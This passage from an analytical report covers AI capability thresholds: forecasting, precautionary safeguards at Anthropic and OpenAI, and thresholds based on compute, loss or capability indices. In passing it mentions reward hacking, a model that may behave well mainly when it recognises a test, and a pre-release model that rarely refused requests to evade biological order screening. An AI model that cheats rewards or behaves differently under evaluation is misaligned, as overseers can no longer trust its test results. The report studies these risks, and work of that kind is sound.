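Most of the remaining 22% concerns wording and procedure. Anthropic might describe new protections as progress on its roadmap without saying that it has activated anything. A company selling shares to the public may also weigh its liability before making formal declarations. Anthropic could also publish late or rename its tiers. Suppose the safeguards route had a 70% chance and a statement about a specific model had an independent 25% chance, for a combined 77.5%. If the person resolving the question decided that the new protections were only "policy updates", the forecast would fall to 25% even though no model had changed.

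When a milestone is vaguer, forecasters may only be able to predict whether people will judge that it has been reached. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere mentions at least five competing definitions of "human-level" AI and points out that precise definitions take a lot of work. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a detailed definition, covering the share of tasks, the standard of human worker and the cost, but still asked its panel to predict when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed.

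### What scaling laws predict

Forecasters can predict one feature of a new model quite well before anyone trains it. A scaling law relates the computing power $C$ used in a model's initial training to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

$$L(C)=L_\infty+aC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, and researchers estimate $a$ and $\alpha$ from smaller models. The curve is smooth, so they can extend it to a larger model trained in the same way.

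Scores on particular tasks have been harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* identifies one cause, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. To get from the loss to a score, researchers take the probability the model gives to the correct answer, compare it with the probabilities of the few wrong answers listed, and mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability. Each step weakens the relationship with scale.

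Wrong answers make the score hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the most tempting wrong one 15%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The probability of the correct answer, which the scaling law tracks, has risen, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. The researchers think that scaling laws for wrong answers may be possible.

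This explanation covers multiple-choice tests. A model breaking into a network has to choose many times in a row, from far more than four options. If an attack takes 50 steps and all must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the attack from 8% to 61%. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about the success rate per step can therefore be very wrong about the chance of completing the attack.

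Scaling laws can help rank two models that a developer trains in the same way. The one trained with much more computing power should have the lower loss. This prediction is much weaker for models from developers who use different data and methods.

### Predicting who will lead

Fewer forecasts about which developer will have the best model are on record. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, predicted in 2024 that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, did so. The threshold in this forecast was another model, so anyone could check whether it had been crossed by giving both models the same tests. A single success doesn't show much skill, though, and the same review got other predictions wrong.

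Even asking which companies lead requires a definition of "leading." Sempere's forecasting group counted a company as a "leading lab" if, in the past two years, it had done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This definition can include newcomers that a fixed list would miss, but it admits many companies and doesn't rank them.

METR's measurements show how quickly first place can change. On its original suite, the lead in time horizon passed from Anthropic to OpenAI in April 2025, to xAI in July, back to OpenAI in August and to Anthropic again in December. These dates are when METR added each model to its chart. Some of the leads were well within the measurement error, such as Grok 4's 109 minutes against o3's 94.

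A forecaster in April 2025 who knew the trend exactly would still have needed to know when each company would release its next model. Suppose two developers follow the same trend, which doubles every four months, and each releases a model every four months, two months after its rival. Every new model then beats the rival's latest by about 41%, and whoever released last is in the lead. A delay of a few weeks can change who leads on 31 December, but it delays the first crossing of a fixed threshold by at most those few weeks. Forecasting the leader is therefore harder than forecasting the crossing when rivals are close and everyone agrees where the threshold is. Forecasting the leader is much easier when one developer is a year ahead, because a rival would need about three extra doublings to catch up.

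## What should be done when the evidence cannot settle the question?

A developer has to decide about safeguards even when nobody can tell whether its model has crossed a threshold, and releasing the model without them is also a decision. Needless safeguards waste time and money and cause some legitimate requests to be refused, but leaving out necessary ones could allow a catastrophe. Because the second mistake is usually much worse, it can make sense to add safeguards even when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is far below 50%.

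### How likely does a crossing have to be?

Suppose a needless safeguard costs $A$, a missed crossing costs $B$, and the model has crossed the threshold with probability $p$. If the developer adds the safeguard, the expected loss is $(1-p)A$, because the expense is wasted only if the model has not crossed. If the developer leaves it out, the expected loss is $pB$. Adding the safeguard is the better choice when

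$$p>\frac{A}{A+B}$$

If missing a crossing would be 20 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard, the developer should add the safeguard when the chance of a crossing is above 1/21, or about 5%. The cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and about 1% if a missed crossing is 100 times as bad.

Safeguards also cost something when the model does need them, and they don't stop every attack. If a safeguard costs $C$ in either case and prevents a share $r$ of a harm $H$, it is worth adding when

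$$p>\frac{C}{rH}$$

If a harm would be 21 times as large as the cost of a safeguard that fully prevents it, the safeguard is worth adding when the probability of the harm is above 5%. If the safeguard would prevent only a third of the harm, that probability has to be above 14%.

The rule implies that a model must score well below a threshold before a developer can do without the safeguards. If the shared error in the earlier error model is 8 points, the model's own error is 3 and the uncertainty about where the threshold lies is 5, their combined standard deviation is 9.9 points. Without other evidence, a model has to score about 16.5 points below the threshold before the chance that it has crossed drops to 5%. On an index that rises 15 points a year, the developer would add safeguards about 13 months before its models' scores reached the threshold. If only the model's own error remained,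 the margin would be 5 points, or four months.

A ranking has no such rule for unsettled cases because no fixed action follows from it. Wrongly choosing Alder would hurt a customer about as much as wrongly choosing Birch, so the customer can take whichever is more likely to be better, even at 51%. A developer that wants to release a model without safeguards has to be about 95% sure that the model has not crossed the threshold. Threshold verdicts are also often less certain than rankings, even though acting on them requires more certainty.

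### Claude Opus 4 and its uplift trial

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. They include stronger barriers to misuse and security against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections. But its policy, as described in *Activating ASL3 protections*, required them unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold for helping people with basic technical training obtain biological or similar weapons.

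The company's most direct evidence was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4. The average with Sonnet 4 was 1.70 times the control group's, and the average with Opus 4 was 2.53 times.

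Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. If one of the nine people in the control group had scored 27 points lower, the group's average would have been 22% instead of 25%, and the ratio would have been 2.9.

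The trial also could not have shown significant added risk by Anthropic's own measure. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two average scores, the trial could not have reached it either, since perfect plans would have scored only 0.75 higher than the control group. A trial with this control score could only reassure Anthropic or leave the question open.

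The uncertainty in the ratio depends on what the ± figures mean. The table gives rough results for three common meanings, with nine people in each group and no other evidence.

| Meaning of the ± figures | 95% range for Opus 4's ratio | Chance the true ratio is above 2.8 | Opus 4's lead over Sonnet 4, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 3.7 |
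| 95% margin of error of the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 2.4 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% | 1.2 |

Under all three, the chance that the true ratio was above the acceptable range is far more than 5%. Under the first two, the trial still shows quite clearly that people did better with Opus 4 than with Sonnet 4, though it may exaggerate the lead because the Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the released one. The small trial could therefore support a ranking of the two models without settling whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

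A ratio above 2.8 doesn't necessarily mean the model was dangerous. The chance of a ratio above 5 is below 1% under the first two meanings and about 11% under the third. Whether the trial alone justified the safeguards therefore depends on how risky a ratio between 2.8 and 5 is, which Anthropic's ranges don't specify.

Anthropic's other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled the threshold out and one above 80% would have ruled it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial also made at least one critical error. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the uncertain range between 50%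 and 80%, and Anthropic released it under the weaker ASL-2 protections. So scores in that range didn't automatically lead to stronger safeguards.

The randomised laboratory trial by Active Site later found that language models from summer 2025 gave novices no clear benefit. That is some evidence that the stronger protections weren't yet needed, but it doesn't make the decision a mistake. A developer that acts at a 5% chance should expect most of its borderline alarms to be false. If it adds safeguards to 20 models that each have a 5% chance of having crossed, about 19 of those decisions will be unnecessary. The total loss from those 19 is $19A$, slightly less than the loss from the one missed crossing that safeguarding all 20 avoids.

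Anthropic had also made the precaution easier to take by preparing for it. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the protections while its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. A developer that starts building safeguards only after an unclear test result must also delay the release, which makes $A$ larger and waiting for proof more tempting.

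### Precautionary verdicts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although the *ChatGPT agent* system card says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that the system performed much like earlier models, such as o3, on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. But for the first time, OpenAI based its case for safety on its safeguards instead of on a lack of dangerous ability.

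This decision also matters for interpreting the AI Digest survey, whose median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk level to High during 2025. Respondents had to predict both what OpenAI's models could do and how much evidence the company would require before raising the level. A company that acts on a 5% chance that its model has crossed a threshold will declare the threshold met much earlier than one that waits for proof, even if their models are identical.

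In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to hacking. A model has High capability in this area if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose one indicator test for each skill. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it could no longer rule the capability out.

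GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking challenges and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known kinds of flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference was about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, the skill CVE-Bench is supposed to measure. OpenAI placed the two models on opposite sides of the threshold, though these two tests could hardly have shown which was better.

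Google DeepMind gives some of these uncertain cases a separate status by setting an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level but not the level itself, and it responded with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Readers can tell from such a report that the developer has seen a warning sign but has not concluded that the model reached the level. OpenAI uses "High" both for models it has concluded crossed the threshold and for models that only might have, so readers need the accompanying explanation to tell which is meant.

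A developer can also take precautions until it can reach a firmer verdict, as OpenAI did when it moved from "cannot rule out" to a Critical verdict on Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports evidence much closer to a demonstration than the earlier indicator tests. In a test on flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Once a developer has put safeguards in place, the most it can gain from better tests is to avoid keeping safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. That gain is larger the longer the safeguards would otherwise stay.

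In November, OpenAI rated both of its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these ratings and notes that only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had set preliminary thresholds on three of its Critical-level biology tests, partly from a survey of 14 experts. On one of these tests, predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the model scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI admitted that such thresholds are difficult to set, so a score below one is weaker evidence than it appears.

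Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had crossed neither CB-2 nor the research threshold, although it was uncertain about the second. It did not take the precautionary route.

### Is precaution worth what it costs?

Biosecurity specialists outside the AI companies have welcomed these decisions. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. A developer can relax a safeguard when better evidence arrives, but it can't take back dangerous help that a model has already given.

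Safeguards also burden legitimate users, especially in cybersecurity, where a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from its owner or from an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted access for cyber* that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith work harder. Restrictions that stop defenders from finding flaws may even leave systems easier to attack. These harms count toward $A$. If they raise $A$ until a missed crossing is only four times as harmful as a needless safeguard, the developer should act at a probability of 20% instead of 5%.

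OpenAI lowers $A$ by giving trusted users wider access while keeping the restrictions for everyone else. $A$ is probably lower in biology, where fewer people have a legitimate need for the blocked help. Anthropic described the restrictions on Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain tasks related to developing weapons. It therefore makes little sense to use one probability for every kind of threshold.

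Precaution can also make labels less informative. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a High label in biology with almost the same explanation as for ChatGPT agent, and it has kept the label for later models in the series. By November 2026 the company had gone from treating models as High to determining that they met the threshold, but the label stayed the same. Readers can't tell from it which of these models is the most capable, or which ones OpenAI has good evidence about.

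A precautionary verdict is also hard to reverse. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge relevant to weapons have saturated. If a test is too easy to show that one model is below the threshold, it can't show that for a stronger successor either. The verdict may then become permanent without anyone confirming that a model crossed the threshold.

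Defenders of precaution can argue that the label only has to trigger safeguards, and that people who want a ranking can look at the scores. Higher levels also separate some models. For example, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity and Astra at Critical. But readers can still mistake a possible crossing for a confirmed one. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company said in its announcement that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. Publishing the estimated chance of a crossing next to the label would prevent this confusion.

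A more troubling objection is that a developer can declare a threshold met when it gives up little by doing so. If the required safeguards are already in place, $A$ is close to zero, and under the rule the developer should declare a crossing at almost any probability. If a missed crossing is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a probability of 0.1% is enough. Outsiders then learn very little about the model from the declaration. They learn more when the developer gives something up, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its own work on Astra.

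Declaring that a threshold has been crossed can still be useful when it places little burden on the developer, because the protection comes from the safeguards rather than the label. It is more worrying when a developer reduces that burden by weakening the requirements that follow a crossing, since it can then appear cautious while doing less.

### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 required the company to apply safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under the opposite rule, the developer would not have to do anything until someone showed that the model had crossed the threshold. Alternatively, with neither side right by default, the decision could depend on how probable a crossing is and how harmful it would be to miss one. If a missed crossing is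 20 times as bad as applying safeguards, anyone who wants to go without them has to show that the probability of a crossing is below 5%.

The lowest answer in Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 covered any probability below 50%. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that they put the probability below 5%.

The burden of proof also affects how much developers test. If safeguards are required only after someone demonstrates the dangerous ability, a developer that runs few tests is unlikely to have to adopt them. If safeguards are required until the developer rules the ability out, the developer has a reason to test, because testing can show that the safeguards are unnecessary. Thorough tests are rare. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial of how much its model helped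 people with biological weapons. Judged only by published evidence of danger, the other six would have looked safer than Anthropic, which had tested most thoroughly.

Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a rule that demanded proof would require safeguards on every model, even weak ones. The developer needs to say in advance what probability that a model has the ability is low enough to go without safeguards. Without such a number, the people making the decision can interpret "sufficiently far below" however they want.

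Evaluators should also avoid counting the same caution twice. OpenAI counts a model's refusals as successes when it judges thresholds, so that refusing doesn't hide the model's ability. This raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 48% to 63% on one test of fixing laboratory errors. Anthropic chose a conservative range for its uplift trial because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Both choices are reasonable, but if evaluators push the estimated probability up and then also act at 5%, they are in effect acting at a lower probability than they intended. It is cleaner to estimate the probability as accurately as possible, and to account for the harm a wrong decision could do only when choosing the probability at which to act.

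### The developer as judge

A developer that judges its own model pays much of the cost of safeguards, through lost sales and delay, while the public would bear most of a catastrophe. If the developer bears all of $A$ but only a share $k$ of $B$, the probability at which acting pays for the developer is

$$\frac{A}{A+kB}$$

With $B$ at 20 times $A$ and $k$ at 10%, this comes to 33%. Between 5% and 33%, the public would want the safeguards, but a developer that considered only its own losses would not. Legal liability and reputational damage raise $k$ and narrow this range. A developer may also have the opposite incentive, since announcing that its model is dangerously capable may attract customers and investors.

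The developer also writes the rules it applies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out still didn't publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had announced that the model didn't need it. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The Opus 4 system card describes the more advanced biological threat that Anthropic tested for at that level, but calls the work preliminary. Anthropic may well have been right that Opus 4 was far below ASL-4, but outsiders had no finished standard for checking that conclusion.

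Independent testers can reduce the problem without taking over the decision. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its release, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test about evading the screening of biological orders, on which an early version with the external filters switched off rarely refused requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

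SecureBio's work improved a safeguard, but OpenAI still decided which threshold the model had crossed and whether to release it. To correct for the developer's incentives, someone who doesn't pay for safeguards would have to decide how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before safeguards become mandatory. That choice determines how much doubt the public has to accept. The developer could still supply most of the evidence.

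## How can a threshold be designed so that it still guides decisions?

A threshold guides decisions if crossing it prompts someone to act early enough to help, and if false alarms are rare enough that people keep responding. Even a precisely worded threshold can fail to do this if dangerous models stay below it, or if the developer learns of a crossing months later.

### Working out an early-warning line

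Developers can allow for uncertainty by acting at a lower level of ability than the one they fear. Suppose evaluators think a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and time horizons double every four months. They test every three months, so models can gain 0.75 doublings between tests. They allow one more doubling for noise in the measurement and one for elicitation better than their own. That makes 2.75 doublings, which puts the early-warning threshold at

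$$\frac{40}{2^{2.75}}\approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

In general, if evaluators test every $m$ months, the doubling time is $D$ months, and the allowances for noise and elicitation are $n$ and $g$ doublings, models reach the warning line

$$m+D(n+g)$$

months before they reach the dangerous level. Here that is 3 + 4 × 2, or 11 months. Evaluators may notice up to three months late, so if their measurements are accurate, the alarm sounds 8 to 11 months early. If noise and weak elicitation each hide a full doubling, it sounds at most three months early and possibly only just in time.

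| Change to the example | Warning line | Months before the 40-hour level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | 11 |
| Tests every month | 8.4 hours | 9 |
| Tests every six months | 3.5 hours | 14 |
| Half a doubling each for noise and elicitation | 12 hours | 7 |
| A sevenfold allowance for elicitation | 1.7 hours | 18 |
| Horizons double every three months | 5 hours | 9 |

With an eleven-month margin, a developer that releases a model every two months would put safeguards on about five models that don't need them. That can still be worthwhile when missing a crossing is far worse than adding a needless safeguard, but customers would have requests refused for most of a year. More frequent testing shortens the margin only a little, because noise and elicitation account for eight of the eleven months. Better elicitation and longer test suites shorten it more.

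The developer can also make the alarm easier to act on. It could start building safeguards and running harder tests at 6 hours, then switch the safeguards on at about 12 hours, which would give it four months to build them. But this reduces the margin, because a 12-hour line leaves room for only half a doubling for noise and half a doubling for elicitation.

An early threshold also falls within the range that tests can still measure. In May 2026, METR's task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it could have confirmed a crossing at 6 hours but not at 40.

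METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, has developers publish two sets of numbers. If a model scores below the "early warning thresholds", the developer is confident that it has not reached the dangerous level. The "hazardous capability indicators" are the developer's best estimate of how a model at that level would score. In the example, these would be 6 and 40 hours, and anyone could see how large the safety margin is. The template also has developers evaluate again whenever a model has had four times the effective training compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months.

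Slow tests also use up some of the margin. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists realistic testing timelines among the things developers should plan for. With a four-month doubling time, an eight-week trial with human participants lasts almost half a doubling period.

### Training compute

Developers and lawmakers have set or proposed thresholds based on several quantities other than hours. These quantities become known at different times, and thresholds based on them miss different dangers.

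| Basis for the line | When it is known | How a dangerous model could stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | After initial training | Gains from later training |
| Capability index | After all training | One dangerous skill hidden in an average |
| Harm-relevant tasks | After testing | Weak elicitation |

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use $10^{26}$. A developer can calculate this figure before training, without having to elicit the model's capabilities or judge at what level they become dangerous.

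Thresholds based on training compute suited regulators while developers improved their models mainly through larger initial training runs. As Caputo (2025) explains, governments could track the scarce chips and energy that such runs need, and scaling laws roughly predicted what each run would produce.

Anthropic's recent models don't fit this pattern well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese outlet's account of the company's 4 December disclosures, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Anthropic also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ in a single run, even without limiting its pace of research. Since June, the company has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$.

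The California law can still apply, because a single training run above $10^{26}$ is enough to make a company a frontier developer. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" leaves room for such runs. But models below the threshold don't count as frontier models, however capable they are. backslashN worries more about proposed international agreements, because many rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

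Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a short time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take about $10^{25}$ in two years. A lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Compute is therefore better for deciding whose models need testing than for deciding which models are dangerous. The EU law partly allows for this by letting developers contest the presumption and letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

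### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different basis for thresholds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models and argued that developers should use loss as a common measure. Loss is the prediction error that scaling laws forecast, and perplexity expresses it on another scale. Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

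A limit based on loss would take effect early, because a developer can measure loss before starting reinforcement learning. Loss also doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks do.

It is hard to know at what loss to set the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's expectation that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's blunter remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. In the error model, loss has a small $e$ but a very large $u$, because developers can measure it precisely but don't know what level is dangerous.

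The date of a crossing is uncertain too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Getting from there to 0.70 would take OpenAI about two and a half months at the recent rate, but almost a year and a half at the old one.

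Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's examples, with the figures 机器之心 reports. The AECI is Anthropic's capability index.

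| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data in their own units, so only losses from the same company are comparable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the rate of progress before Mythos Preview at about 15.5 points a year, so that rise represents nearly a year and a half of progress. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not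 an upper bound". Evaluators need an upper bound to show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. Loss can't reliably rank finished models either, since it puts GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

Kaplan's second concern is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it ends pretraining or which objective it trains on. Customers don't pay for low loss, and reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good product. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thinks a developer could surely raise its loss while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about.

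The third concern is that a limit that stops developers from improving pretraining may lead them to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Kaplan considers this riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Anthropic models that went through later training at about the same time, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in the company's automated audits. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so its lower score may partly reflect good behaviour that is specific to tests.

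A smaller problem is that loss per token depends on how a model splits text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second has a 23% lower loss per token. A shared rule could easily avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text for every model.

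OpenAI's proposal mentioned "other measurements", so some of these objections apply to a simpler rule than the one Pachocki had in mind. Loss could still give useful early warning if combined with a measure taken after reinforcement learning.

### Capability indices and demonstrated tasks

Kaplan prefers a capability index measured after all training is complete. A developer could lower its score only by making its product worse or by cheating in a way that auditors might catch.

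An index is much noisier than loss, though. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, GPT-5.2 scores 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. That eight-point range equals about six months of progress at the older rate. If the threshold had been 150, only one of the six highest-scoring models with published intervals, Gemini 3 Pro, would have been clearly above it. The result can also depend on which version of the index is used. o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 146.8 on Epoch AI's, so it would pass a threshold of 148 only on Anthropic's. A policy therefore has to specify the version in advance.

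Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. This affects a safety margin but not the threshold itself, because ten points below the dangerous level may be a comfortable distance on one part of the scale, while on another a single model release could cover it.

An index also averages over many skills, so a model could be unremarkable overall and excellent at virology. METR's template guards against this by barring a developer from relying on low general scores if it has specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

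Thresholds based on demonstrated tasks avoid most disagreements about what the threshold means. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' wording on hacking. One of Meta's scenarios is a fully automated break-in to a well-protected, fully patched corporate network, in a short time or for much less than criminals charge for the service. Magic, a smaller developer, asks whether its model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-day flaws at least tenfold. If a model does either of these in a realistic test, few people would dispute that it is dangerous.

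A threshold that requires a demonstration of the dangerous ability raises few false alarms, but it is crossed late, because the dangerous model already exists by then. The developer can still hold back the release, but it has less time to protect the model from theft or restrict its own staff's use of it. Demonstrations therefore work best as the upper of two thresholds, with the lower one based on easier tasks that an attack requires.

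### Shared floors and risk models

Each developer now chooses the basis and wording of its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them. Companies could still set stricter ones. Common thresholds are needed because the same hacking ability could count as High under OpenAI's policy without reaching Google DeepMind's first level. OpenAI's level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add.

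For hacking and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would base the floor on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year $N$, the chance that an attempt succeeds $P$, and the harm from a success $h$. The harm that AI adds is

$$\Delta H = N_1P_1h_1-N_0P_0h_0$$

where 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does \$1 million of damage. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, damage rises from \$200 million to \$450 million, so the model adds \$250 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If restricting it to trusted customers cuts the added harm to a fifth, that leaves \$50 million. If publishing the weights quadruples it, the total is \$1 billion. One model could then be below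 the floor under one form of release and above it under another, which makes sense if the floor is meant to limit harm.

The inputs to a harm estimate are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about \$500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. If a model added 0.5% to that, the extra harm would be between \$500 million and \$5 billion. California's law uses damage of more than \$1 billion as one mark of a catastrophe, and a floor at that figure would fall inside this range, although the law counts damage from a single incident, so annual totals aren't directly comparable. Two models assessed with the same baseline would rank in the same order whatever the baseline's value.

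Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They chose the hacking figures themselves as illustrations, and they give no number for biology because the evidence is too thin. For automated research, they propose a floor based on the rate of progress, which involves measuring progress, establishing the normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. Any such rule needs to define beforehand where the old trend ends, because a floor at double the normal rate would have given opposite results for Mythos Preview depending on the breakpoint.

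Developers could improve a good deal without waiting for a common minimum standard. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the current median, if it adopted the industry's best existing practice on every point.

For hacking, Jackson and colleagues suggest a different tool, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that point to it. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing a model's messages are, how well it chooses targets, and how many of the messages email filters catch. Analysts set the probabilities using test results, incident reports and expert estimates, and update the network when new evidence arrives.

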